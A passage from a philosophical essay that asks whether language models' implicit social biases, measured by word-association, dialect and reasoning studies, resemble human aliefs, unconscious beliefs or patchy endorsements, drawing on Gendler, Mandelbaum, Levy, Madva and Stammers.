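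The comparison fails on feeling, because Gendler's definition includes "the experience of some affective or emotional state". A model that reads about the Skywalk may well write "I'm terrified", but the fact that people often write this in such places is enough to explain the output. A defender of model aliefs could define fear as whatever state narrows attention and makes avoidance more likely, and suggest that researchers look for activations with that effect. They might find some, but an activation pattern could have fear's effects on a model's output without the model experiencing anything.

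A language model comes closer to meeting the behavioural part of the definition. A raised probability for "Ben" is a bit like a readied movement that may or may not happen. But every state that affects the model's output raises the probability of some word, so if that were enough, the behavioural part wouldn't exclude any of them. In the Skywalk example, "motor routine" refers to something fairly specific, muscle movements that compete with the ones the visitor needs to walk forward. A model that controls a robot could have something similar, but one that only writes text doesn't.

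In her comments on the phrase "mental state", though not in the definition itself, Gendler says that an alief "occurs in the brain of a conscious subject". As a strict requirement, this would exclude every language model without further examination. She explains that she leans towards physicalism and so takes an alief to be a physical state as well, but she doesn't argue that only a brain could have one. She also allows people to have aliefs without being aware of them, so the subject must be conscious but the alief need not be. We could drop the word "brain" without changing her account much, but dropping "conscious" is more difficult as long as the definition includes a feeling.

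Finally, GPT-4's denials may not express beliefs at all, a difference that no single clause of the definition brings out. Until we know whether they do, we can't call its pairing of Ben with the office an alief in conflict with a belief.

### An alief without feeling

Gendler doesn't require an alief to have all three components. She allows that some aliefs may have no obvious feeling or no clear motor routine, and that in others the activation may happen at too low a level to count as representation. An alief might also consist mainly of heightened or dampened attention. A state qualifies if it resembles the paradigm cases closely enough that we want to count it as an alief.

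Whether a language model can have non-paradigm aliefs depends on which components remain. If we remove the fear and the readied muscles from the Skywalk case, we are left with the look of a cliff edge and perhaps some thoughts about falling, which is just an association. A text-only model lacks two components, and Gendler presumably meant to allow only cases that lack one.

Nagel offers a way to resist this conclusion. She thinks feeling isn't essential to alief, since Gendler says only that aliefs "typically" have it. On her reading, two other features define alief. Its representation, unlike a belief's, need not be subject to a standard of accuracy, and it leads to behaviour without the help of a desire. The first feature doesn't separate alief from association, because a bare link can't be inaccurate either. The second might, since "salt" makes you think of "pepper" without making you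 do anything, while the look of the drop stops the visitor even though he wants to go on.

This condition is awkward to apply to a model. If language models have no desires, nothing they do depends on desire, and the condition is trivial. If training has given them something that works like a desire, such as a tendency to carry out the user's instructions, we can ask whether an association works against it. Suppose the user says to assign the workshops strictly by experience, and Julia has more experience of management. A model that follows the instruction might give "Julia" a probability of 0.99 when the other candidate has a woman's name and 0.9 when the other candidate is called Ben. It would get the answer right both times, but the lower probability in the second case would be something like hesitation. If the instruction made the two probabilities equal, the state would be more like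 Price's superstition about ladders.

A lasting effect of this sort would be more than a mere association like the one between "salt" and "pepper". Whether to call it an alief is partly a choice about words, but the term could mislead. Most readers would take it to suggest an uneasy creature that can't help flinching, and the probabilities give no evidence of that. "Association that affects output against instructions" is clumsier but describes only what we would have found.

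### Objections to the category

All of this assumes that alief is a real kind of state in people. Several philosophers doubt it.

Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, asks whether the representation in an alief is a proposition or only a series of associated concepts, and argues that either answer causes a problem. If it's a proposition such as "that is cyanide", alief looks like an ordinary belief together with the feelings and behaviour that usually accompany it. Anyone who believes that there is a tiger in the bed will also feel afraid and get ready to run. Beliefs, like aliefs, can also be unconscious, dispositional and triggered by our surroundings. Feeling may not set alief apart either. Mandelbaum cites work suggesting that every concept has a faint good or bad feeling attached, which would help to explain how people choose a mug without comparing them all, though he says that the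 evidence is still scant.

If the representation is only a series of concepts, it can't explain what Rozin's participants did. Someone who thinks CYANIDE, DANGEROUS, AVOID, one after another, has no reason to avoid the bottle rather than the window. Something has to connect the danger to the bottle. Mandelbaum adds that states of this kind seem to take part in inference. People will pay a lot for clothing that a celebrity has worn, but much less if they learn that someone has washed it since. He thinks they unconsciously take the clothing to contain something of the celebrity, and combine this with what they know about washing. This example is weaker than the bottle, because a fan might openly want clothing with traces of the celebrity on it.

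The best reply is to grant that aliefs can have propositional content and distinguish them from beliefs by how they change. Mandelbaum suggests this himself, and says he would be convinced by a case where evidence changes our beliefs while an alief with propositional content persists. He warns that beliefs can be stubborn too, as when doomsday cults grow more confident after the world fails to end. But the Skywalk visitor seems stubborn in a different way, trembling despite accepting all the evidence about the glass, whereas a cultist has to explain the evidence away.

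We could turn the binding problem into a test for a language model by putting the word "cyanide" on one of three cups in a story. If the model responds warily to all three cups and the spoon, the word has had the diffuse effect we would expect from an association. If it responds warily only to the labelled cup, the state has some structure, and belief and patchy endorsement are the obvious candidates. In a person, alief still adds something, because there is also a fear and a readied movement to account for, but a text-only model has neither.

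Nagel is more sympathetic than Mandelbaum but raises several difficulties, one of which is that Gendler's cases may involve unusually inflexible desires. Perhaps the desire to stay alive is so strong that a merely apparent drop triggers it, and it overrides a weaker desire for a pleasant walk. One reply is that this explanation already includes most of what Gendler wants, because a desire to stay alive gives you no reason to step back from a drop you are certain you can't fall into, unless the appearance of the drop can affect what you do without your believing that you could fall. For models, the objection is a reason to look at goals as well as associations. A model might choose Ben because post-training rewarded answers that sound conventional, and no special link between men and management would be needed to explain the choice.

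She also questions the claim that automatic reactions don't keep up with reality. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that, before participants could report any difference between the decks, they had begun to favour the good ones and to sweat slightly when about to choose from the bad ones. They first reported a hunch at about the fiftieth card, and most could explain it by the eightieth. Other researchers reply that better questions would have revealed conscious knowledge earlier. Even so, gut reactions can clearly track a pattern of wins and losses. Gendler could say that these reactions are beliefs, since they respond to evidence, but they don't seem to involve the considered acceptance that she expects of belief.

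Gendler may have a better answer in her second paper on alief, which Glüer and Wikforss quote. There she says that beliefs change in response to evidence, while aliefs change through habit. The participants learned from repeated exposure to the cards rather than from being told. But this distinction doesn't help sort what a language model has learned, because a model learns even the most accurate facts by repetition.

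Nagel's last example is fear of spiders. On several indirect measures, including the IAT, people with a spider phobia don't score significantly differently from people without one. The researchers suggest that everyone has roughly the same negative association and that phobic people fail to override it. Gendler can accept this and say that we all have the alief but some of us control it better. Nagel points out that she would then have to explain when control succeeds. The same could be true of two chat models with identical pretraining. If one pairs Ben with the office and the other doesn't, they may differ only in how post-training led them to override the link, and we couldn't tell from counting their answers which of them has it.

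Kwong (2012) challenges Gendler more directly in *Resisting Aliefs*, arguing that commonplace attitudes such as beliefs and desires fully explain many of her cases. On the Skywalk, for example, the explanation might be that the visitor stays near the edge because he wants to avoid feeling dizzy and believes he will feel dizzy if he walks to the middle. But this doesn't explain why he feels afraid when he believes he is safe, which is what Gendler introduced alief to explain.

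Perhaps the fear has one explanation and Gendler's other cases have different ones. She mentions that vertigo comes from a mismatch between sight, balance and the sense of the body's position. In another of her examples, she has left her wallet at home, borrows cash, and then rummages in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. That looks like plain habit. She would answer that in each case an appearance sets off a ready-made response that the person's beliefs don't support. The cases do have this in common, but quite different mechanisms could produce such responses.

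Kwong's argument relies on economy: we already credit people with beliefs and desires, so we shouldn't add a new kind of state without need. The argument is weaker for language models, because whether they have beliefs is in dispute. Explaining a model's pairing of Ben with the office by a belief and a desire adds two states that the model may not have.

Glüer and Wikforss also think that an alief can explain an action by its content only if it represents the world as being a certain way. Merely representing a cliff, which could be anywhere, is like finding a scrap of paper in a drawer with the word "cliff" on it. But an alief that represents a cliff as being in front of your feet is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief isolated from the rest of your mind. If the alief's content doesn't help explain what you do, the alief causes a movement but doesn't explain an action. Gendler wants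 alief to fall between a mere cause of movement and a belief. According to Thompson, she later distinguished three ways of responding to a charging bull. A reflex doesn't depend on what you take the bull to be. Responses from belief and alief both do, but only the response from belief changes when you learn more about the bull.

The middle case makes sense for a person because we have flinched at things we knew were harmless. When we ask why a model chose Ben, we can answer that it took him to be better suited or that the office words made his name more probable. For there to be an answer in between, the model would need to have something that corresponds to the flinch.

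Thompson suggests that we already have a category for many of these cases. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich described subdoxastic states, which carry information and contribute to our beliefs without being beliefs. We can't report them, and they enter into only a narrow range of inferences. For example, the states that the visual system uses to work out depth can lead you to believe that one object is nearer than another, but reading about optics won't produce them. Thompson thinks that subdoxastic states, together with ordinary and implicit beliefs, can explain a self-declared egalitarian's biased reactions without alief. Gendler's defenders can answer that Stich's states leave out the feeling, which matters a good deal in the Skywalk case.

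A subdoxastic state needn't involve feeling or bodily movement, which makes the label easier to apply to a language model. But the state must be cut off from most of the system's other information, and we can't assume this of the link between Ben and the office just because the model's output denies that the link exists. Calling the link subdoxastic also assumes that the model has beliefs for it to contribute to.

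## When a model's associations conflict with what it says

Philosophers introduced the concept of alief to explain discordance in people, and GPT-4's answers about Julia and Ben look like discordance too. Researchers have since found similar conflicts in newer models, some involving dialects rather than names. How closely these conflicts resemble Frank's depends on what the models have to do in the tests.

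### Pairing words and choosing people

GPT-4 looked fair by the usual standards. Bai and colleagues first gave it an existing benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the text provided, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. For example, if asked which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job, it would reply that this can't be determined.

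Their own word test covers 21 stereotypes, nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age and weight. The two labels that the model chooses between are sometimes names, like "Julia" and "Ben", and sometimes words like "black" and "white". Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ the categories that the stereotype connects with them, and $N(s, X)$ the number of words from category $X$ that the model gives to label $s$. The score is then

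$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

In one reply about gender and science, GPT-4 assigned English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry to "girl". It assigned physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history to "boy". Five of the seven words for "girl" are humanities and five of the seven for "boy" are sciences, so the score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 3/7$, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that every word was assigned according to the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in a reply about race, where it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

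The eight models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, two Claude 3 models from Anthropic, and four smaller open models based on Meta's Llama. On average they showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race, and the larger models tended to score higher. The paper gives the overall result as a $t$ statistic of 76.39, which is so high largely because there were 33,600 responses. Dividing the statistic by the square root of 33,600 gives about 0.42, so the average score was 0.42 standard deviations above zero, a moderate effect.

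The question about the wedding and management workshops comes from the decision test. In another prompt, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". An unbiased model would make the stereotypical choice half the time. The models made it more often, but the effect was about half as large as in the word tests, at 0.22 standard deviations by the same calculation. They also refused about 20 per cent of the decision prompts and none of the word tests.

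Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word scores predict its decisions. In their regression, a one-unit increase in the word score multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by $e^{0.986} \approx 2.68$, which would take an even chance to about 73 per cent. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its list of word pairs was in the context when it made the decision. It may have chosen Ben for the management workshop only because it had already written "career – Ben". The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two answers come from a common state in the weights.

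The bias also shrank when GPT-4 wrote only one profile and answered yes or no. Its answer was yes for women studying science 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for women studying the humanities. A forced choice between a man and a woman can turn a slight preference like this into a sharp division.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

The word test makes its two groups obvious to the model. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) avoided mentioning race in the prompt by adapting the matched guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. The model reads a tweet in African American English, or one with the same meaning in Standard American English, and supplies a trait for its author. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes of African Americans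 when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models trained with human feedback.

This pattern resembles Frank's case more than the pairing of Ben with the office does, because Frank's prejudice also shows when he assesses someone's work and nobody has mentioned women. The pattern also fits Jessica's suggestion that finetuning changes how a model responds only to prompts like those in its finetuning data, since developers will have worked mainly on questions that name a group.

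The effect persists in models newer than the ones Hofmann tested. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone and for how educated the writer seemed, with average gaps of 0.77 and 0.69. They also all rated the writers as less hireable, by an average of 0.31. The gap for intelligence was 0.18 and was statistically significant in only 11 models.

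A model that calls a text unprofessional may be reporting how it would strike many employers, which is knowledge of other people's prejudices. The paper objects that African American English follows its own full set of rules, so nothing in the language justifies the lower rating. That's correct, but a model could represent both this fact and the employers' prejudice. A low rating for intelligence is harder to explain this way, but the evidence for such a rating is also weaker.

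Later studies also suggest that more than race is involved. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied judgements about housing and included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found covert bias along both racial identity and prestige. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning either separately or together, and found that comparison increased dialect bias, as it had with Bai's decisions.

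Naming the group doesn't always make a model more polite, though. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, which mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families ("doekoe", for instance, means money). In a version of Bai's test, they asked seven models to assign each word, from Straattaal or Standard Dutch, to one of two people, one with a name like Mohamed or Samira and the other with a name like Thomas or Laura. The average scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the prompt explicitly labelled the varieties and the people's backgrounds, scores rose by about 0.36. The paper also cites similar results for German dialects, where models linked speakers with traits like "uneducated" more strongly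 if the prompt named the dialect.

So explicit labels suppressed the stereotype in one case and strengthened it in the others. The most likely explanation is that developers have trained models heavily on what to say about race in America and much less on what to say about Dutch and German dialects. Straattaal also emerged among migrant communities, so its link with migrants is partly accurate and there is no reason for a model to deny it. If this is right, discordance appears where training has targeted what a model says, and is not a general feature of how language models work.

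### Whether direct and indirect answers come apart

Implicit and explicit measures correlate only weakly in people, and Oldenhof and colleagues checked whether the same holds for models. Their 83 human participants took an IAT and rated Straattaal directly on a scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background", and the two measures correlated at only 0.19. For the models, word scores and direct ratings correlated at 0.58 without explicit labels, and more strongly with them. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that models may lack anything like the human distinction between automatic and controlled processing, and that both tasks bring out the same learned associations.

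The two correlations aren't really comparable. The human one is across individuals, while the other is across seven models, each tested with an instruction to answer as a Straattaal user, an instruction to answer as a non-user, and no such instruction. A model that knows little about Straattaal will score near zero on both tasks, and the instruction to answer as a user generally lowered scores on both. Either effect would produce a correlation even if every model had two separate kinds of state.

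Results from people who took the models' test are better evidence. Forty Dutch speakers assigned Straattaal and Standard Dutch words to the same kinds of names, without time pressure. Their average score was 0.84, and 100 of the 160 completed tests were perfectly stereotypical. Oldenhof and colleagues think the participants noticed that there were two kinds of words and two kinds of names, and matched them up. Sorting words this way is deliberate rather than automatic. The models' answers varied more from word to word, so the models may not have used the same strategy. But a test that fails to isolate implicit attitudes in people is a poor basis for attributing them to a model.

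Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, reports what looks like plain hypocrisy. Each of 24 models did three things.

- It sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" or "other-interest". The average score was 0.87, on the same scale from −1 to 1.
- It rated its own altruism on 15 items. The average was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5 per cent.
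- It made forced choices in 17 scenarios, and took the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time.

Andric concludes that models systematically overestimate their altruism, while warning that the word test measures "explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious implicit attitudes". The warning could be stronger, since a high score shows only that the model knows "generous" means something close to "concerned with others". The gap between self-report and behaviour is also doubtful, because one is a rating on a seven-point scale and the other is a share of choices, and there is no reason an accurate self-report should make the two percentages equal. In one scenario, the models advised a friend whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and telling a friend to wait isn't selfish.

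Word scores didn't predict choices either. The correlation was 0.22, but with only 24 models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.57, so the two could still be related. The pilot study is more revealing, because when its scenarios offered a balanced option between selfish and altruistic, every model chose it every time.

### What reasoning changes

Newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. People tend to give answers closer to their avowed values when they have time to deliberate, so we might expect reasoning to do the same for a model. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, using Bai's word test on 15 of the stereotypes and running each one 50 times.

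| Model | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the drop. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They did the same with Gemini and found no significant change. Llama had no such switch, so they told it to think step by step instead.

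Across the models, reasoning made the largest difference to the links between race and guilt and between gender and careers, both notorious stereotypes. It made almost no difference for skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words like "dark" and "thin" have other uses, which may hide the stereotype.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the experiment with words that carry no social stereotype. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears near words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". Models tended to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning didn't reduce this tendency in any of them. If reasoning generally replaced association with considered judgement, it should have reduced the tendency here too. They think it more likely that reasoning brings in values from post-training, which include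 avoiding racism but don't cover the verb "cause".

The models' direct ratings of the two groups of words didn't differ significantly, which Apsel and Jones take to show that the models consider the words neutral. But with only four words in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. If there was one, the pairings agreed with the ratings, and there was no conflict for reasoning to resolve.

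Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the human Implicit Association Test (IAT) by counting the tokens a model writes before it answers instead of measuring reaction times. In one test, they told the model to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and then asked where "Steve" belongs. The instruction determines the right answer in both cases. Four of the five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still wrote significantly more in most of the ten tests when the instruction went against the usual association. Some of the tests covered uncontroversial subjects, such as flowers and insects.

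This longer reasoning resembles the hesitation that would show an association working against an instruction, but it may have other causes. A model told to file all men under "family" may reason for longer because the instruction is odd and it is checking that it has understood. The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the reverse pattern for race and gender, which Lee and Lai attribute to safety training that made it flag or reject sensitive associations. For that model, at least, some of the reasoning counted seems to be about whether the task is acceptable.

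### Three readings of the conflict

The most natural description is that a model has two kinds of state, as Frank seems to. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, call the bias "unconscious" and say that word tests probe a model's internal "beliefs", though the quotation marks are theirs. A more careful version is that pretraining produces the associations and post-training adds the avowals. The wide gap between the two in the newer models Hofmann tested fits this well. So does an experiment that Lee and Lai describe, in which GPT-3.5 completed sentences like "women are nurses as men are surgeons" and then labelled its own completions as wrong.

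But post-training may also add to the covert prejudice, even while it improves the avowals. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use in post-training, often favour White Mainstream English over African American English. The result with "cause" and "restore" also counts against the stronger claim that models have an automatic system and a deliberate one that reasoning switches on.

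Oldenhof and colleagues prefer to say that the model has one set of learned associations, which different prompts bring out differently. They note that the model uses the same parameters in both tasks, but this alone proves little, because Frank uses the same brain to profess equality and to hire men. Stronger support comes from how easily labels, side-by-side comparison and a change of perspective shift the answers. Models told to answer as a Straattaal user rated Straattaal more favourably than Standard Dutch, a swing of 56 points on a 100-point scale compared with no instruction. Nobody would posit a separate attitude for each of these prompts. But this reading could accommodate almost any result unless it also predicts which prompts will bring out which associations. It did not predict that naming the group would have opposite effects in American English and Dutch.

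It's also possible that the model is only complying with an odd request. Nothing but a stereotype suggests which preschooler should draw "painful". The Dutch participants approached the word test this way, and models in Andric's pilot chose the balanced option when they had one. On this reading, a high score shows that the model knows the stereotype and recognizes that the task calls for it. A simple check would be to let the model write "either" after each word. If it did so for "career" and "office", we could infer little about its attitudes from Bai's results. Another check is to avoid offering two groups. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, build networks from the words that models produce in response to a cue and simulate how activation spreads through them. They still find social biases, only some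 of which resemble people's.

Compliance explains the dialect results much less well. Companies do use models to rate the tone of texts, a model rating one text at a time doesn't have to rank anyone below anyone else, and nothing in the prompt points to race. These results are the best evidence of discordance in language models, whereas the word test is compatible with a model that has only understood the puzzle. Having a model reason before it answers doesn't settle which reading is right, because the model might override an association, bring up other associations by writing about fairness, or recognize a stereotype puzzle and decline to give the stereotyped answer.

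The dialect results match one part of Gendler's definition of alief rather well, because the way a text looks triggers the response regardless of what the model says about race. But they provide no evidence of the feeling or the readiness to move that the definition also includes, and the model's praise for African Americans, like GPT-4's denials, may not express a belief.

A conflict between a model's associations and what it says doesn't show that the associations aren't beliefs. Mandelbaum takes human implicit attitudes to be unconscious beliefs, and a model could likewise believe that people who write in a certain dialect are less educated, even if training stops it from saying so when a prompt names the group. To rule this out, we would have to show that the association persists despite relevant evidence. If a model reads that a chemistry professor wrote a tweet and still rates her as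 poorly educated because of her dialect, that would be a reason to call its state something less than a belief. Matched guise experiments usually give the model little besides the tweet, so a prejudiced belief would produce the same ratings as an association that falls short of belief.

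## Patchy endorsement, and the test of negation

A model that still rates a chemistry professor as poorly educated because of her dialect fails to respond to evidence. People who clearly have beliefs sometimes ignore evidence too, so one such failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks a belief. We also need to know how many failures, and of what kind, a state can show and still be a belief. Neil Levy's category of patchy endorsement is meant for states that fail too often to be beliefs but play too large a role in inference to be mere associations.

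Levy (2014), in *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, puts human implicit attitudes in this category. His argument goes like this:

1. Beliefs respond to evidence and combine with a person's other mental states in inference, and they do both systematically.
2. Implicit attitudes take part in some inferences, which mere associations can't do, so they have propositional structure.
3. They respond to evidence and take part in inference only in places, and the gaps are much larger than the ones we find in beliefs.
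4. Implicit attitudes are therefore neither associations nor beliefs, but a kind of their own.

Stammers reports one of Levy's examples of a belief, the belief that it's raining. It works together with your desire to stay dry, your belief that wet roads are dangerous, and many other attitudes. In a later paper, *Am I A Racist?*, Levy accepts that people resist evidence against claims central to their identity, but he thinks we should be impressed by how often they give in. Decisive evidence can end a belief at once, and almost everybody accepts that their body is mortal, however much they would like to think otherwise.

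The word "endorsement" is a little misleading, because the person needn't agree with the content. In a reply to a reader on Brains, Levy explains that the state has assertoric content, meaning that it represents something as being so. Frank could have a patchy endorsement of the claim that men are better at the job while sincerely rejecting that claim. "Patchy" also covers more than missing responses. Levy thinks these states take part in some of the inferences that beliefs do, plus others of their own, and that they sometimes change in response to things that aren't evidence.

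Suppose Frank's attitude leads him to conclude that he should hire a man. According to Stammers, Levy denies that this is a proper inference, because it bypasses too much of what Frank also thinks, including his belief in equality. The attitude may only incline him towards some options. In the Brains discussion, Levy describes one way this could happen. A man seems to Frank to fit a stereotypically male job better, so he unwittingly asks for more evidence that a woman can do it. In hiring studies, people choose the man and cite his qualifications as the reason, but they still choose the man when the researchers give those qualifications to the woman.

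### The evidence for patches

Levy needs cases where implicit attitudes fail in ways that beliefs don't. One example is the implicit preferences that Gregg and colleagues created, which Levy says persisted even after participants were told that the researchers had mixed up the two groups. But such preferences did weaken when people supposed the opposite. Patchiness is compatible with both results, which is a weakness as well as a strength, because Levy gives no rule for predicting which evidence will change an implicit attitude.

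His example of an attitude that changes when it shouldn't comes from an experiment about Pokémon. In *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test*, Han, Olson and Fazio (2006) gave psychology students cards showing that one obscure character, Shelder, was a better fighter than another, Metapod. The students rated both characters and wrote down up to five reasons for their choice. They then watched a video, presented as part of a study of children's decision-making, that gave an opinion either supporting or contradicting what they had learned. Students who heard the contradictory opinion rated its source as irrational and foolish. Yet they showed a weaker preference on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) than students who heard the supporting one.

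Levy, who describes the participants as children, takes this to show that testimony can change an implicit attitude even when the person rejects it. Stammers describes the same result as a failure to update after being told that the testimony was incorrect. If either description is right, the testimony changed the attitude but the information that it was wrong did not change it back, which would be very odd for a belief.

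Han and colleagues conclude instead that the standard IAT picks up "extrapersonal associations", which people remember but which aren't part of their own attitude. Someone who loves candy bars may still find "apples" easier to sort with "pleasant", because they have heard that an apple a day keeps the doctor away. Han and colleagues also used a priming test, which measures whether a very brief glimpse of a character makes people quicker to recognise good or bad words, and the foolish opinion had no effect on it. In a second experiment, the opinion's effect on the IAT disappeared when they changed the labels from "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to "I like" and "I don't like" and removed the error messages.

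So the video may have changed the students' test results without changing their attitudes. Levy could say that an extrapersonal association is itself an implicit state worth classifying, but it would be closer to a mere association than to an endorsement, because the result doesn't require it to represent Metapod as better. The distinction is also useful for language models, which have read an enormous number of opinions that they may have no tendency to assert. A word-sorting task is a poor way to find out which of those opinions a model would act on.

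Levy puts most weight on negation. He thinks Rozin's participants avoided the sugar labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison" because the process behind their reluctance did not register the word "not". If implicit attitudes are regularly insensitive to negation, they cannot support a great many inferences, because "this is poison" and "this is not poison" lead to opposite conclusions about almost everything that matters.

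### Madva's condition

Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, makes negation part of the definition of belief. He thinks Levy's requirements are too strict, because infants, animals and dogmatic adults all seem to have beliefs that don't readily change with the evidence or combine with everything else in their minds. His weaker requirement is that a belief must be sensitive to the logical form of other mental states. It must respond to words like "not" and "if", or their equivalents in thought, as well as to the concepts those words connect.

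His illustration is a conversation between Madeleine and her friend Theo. Theo tells her that their friend Mason is a john, meaning a man who pays for sex. Madeleine can't believe it of a friend, and accuses Theo of spreading rumours. She may be ignoring good evidence, but she understands what he said and why it would be bad news, so her beliefs are sensitive to logical form. In another version, she muddles the names and asks what kind of mason John is. Theo tells her that John isn't a mason. She agrees, then asks again what kind of mason he is. The more often Theo denies it, the more she treats John as a mason. The process behind her response seems to register "John" and "mason" but not what Theo says about how they are related.

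Madva turns this into two tests. A state must respond differently to thoughts that differ in logical form, such as "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason". It must also respond similarly to thoughts that share a logical form, such as "I'm not kidding you" and "I kid you not". Occasional slips don't count as failures. The tests apply to simple cases where the person is paying attention and could correct a mistake.

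He thinks implicit attitudes fail the test of negation, though he says the evidence has serious gaps. In an experiment by Kawakami and colleagues, participants repeatedly pressed "no" when a face and a word formed a stereotypical pair and "yes" when the pair went against the stereotype, and their bias decreased. But when Gawronski and colleagues separated the two tasks, saying yes to counterstereotypes reduced bias and saying no to stereotypes increased it. Participants seem to have learned from whichever pairs they attended to, whether they accepted or rejected them. However, Gawronski and colleagues had no group that said no to counterstereotypes, so their experiment doesn't compare accepting and rejecting the same pairs.

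An experiment by Moran and Bar-Anan avoids stereotypes. Participants learned about four kinds of alien. One appeared just before a pleasant melody began and another just before it stopped. The other two did the same with a horrifying scream.

| The alien appears when | Participants say they like it | Implicit measure |
|---|---|---|
| the melody starts | more | more |
| the melody stops | less | more |
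| the scream starts | less | less |
| the scream stops | more | less |

People sensibly said they liked the alien that ended the scream, but the implicit measure reflected only which sound each alien had appeared with. Madva concludes that implicit attitudes depend on the order and closeness of experiences in space and time, not on how the person understands them.

The same scores could also come from a state whose content is the proposition "This alien turns up when there is screaming", which is true of both aliens in the bottom rows. Madva replies to a view of this kind that the participants also knew which alien brought relief, and used this knowledge when they said what they liked. An attitude that ignored such relevant information would at least be a poor candidate for belief.

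There is much less evidence for the test with matching logical forms. In a computer task, participants have to press "shoot" if a person on the screen is holding a gun and "don't shoot" if the person is holding a phone, and many are quicker to shoot unarmed Black people than unarmed White people. Mendoza and colleagues found that rehearsing the plan "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun" didn't help, but participants who rehearsed "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot" became significantly more accurate. The plans require the same action in the same circumstances, but only the second puts the gun before the shooting, the order in which they occur in the task. Madva suspects that this is why it worked, but admits that the two sentences aren't perfectly matched and that a single study doesn't show much.

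Levy finds that implicit attitudes are partly sensitive to content, but Madva suspects that they are not sensitive to it at all. Reading that a man called Bob yells at his wife may produce an unpleasant feeling, which then becomes linked to Bob's face. On this view, the resulting attitude looks like a response to what the sentence means but comes only from the feeling it caused. In one study, participants read good things about Bob while negative words flashed up too quickly to notice. They reported a favourable opinion of him, but their implicit attitude was negative, in line with the flashed words.

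### Stammers's objection

Stammers holds that some implicit attitudes are sensitive to logic. Armstrong and Dienes flashed instructions to pick or not to pick a particular word, too briefly for participants to be aware of them. Participants followed both kinds of instruction slightly more often than chance. In a study by Peters and Gawronski, participants saw strangers alongside words for character traits, and learned that some of the words described the opposite of the person's real character. On the implicit measure, participants evaluated a person falsely described as good more negatively than one truly described as bad, which is the reverse of what mere pairing with the words would predict.

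She also cites experiments in which flashing "9 − 4 − 3" made people quicker to say "two". Levy suggests that an attitude may dispose a person towards some responses without playing any part in inference. Stammers replies that people could then need a thousand separate dispositions, one for each sum of this kind, and that it's hard to see why they would all favour the right answer. A fleeting response to a sum may not, however, be the same sort of thing as a lasting attitude towards women.

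If some implicit attitudes respond to logic, Levy can't say that beliefs have a kind of responsiveness that implicit attitudes always lack. He has to rely on a difference in degree. Stammers argues that this commits him to two claims. Let $r(x)$ be how widely a state $x$ responds to relevant content. Every belief $b$ must then be more responsive than every implicit attitude $a$:

$$r(b) > r(a) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } a$$

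There must also be a clear gap between the least responsive belief and the most responsive implicit attitude, or the border between the two kinds would be arbitrary. She spells out how large it has to be. The most responsive implicit attitude must be closer to the least responsive one than to any belief:

$$r(b_{\min}) - r(a_{\max}) > r(a_{\max}) - r(a_{\min})$$

Implicit attitudes must be more like each other than like any belief. If they ranged from 10 to 30 on some scale, every belief would have to score above 50. Beliefs must likewise be more like each other than like any implicit attitude. A single belief that scored below a single implicit attitude would refute both claims.

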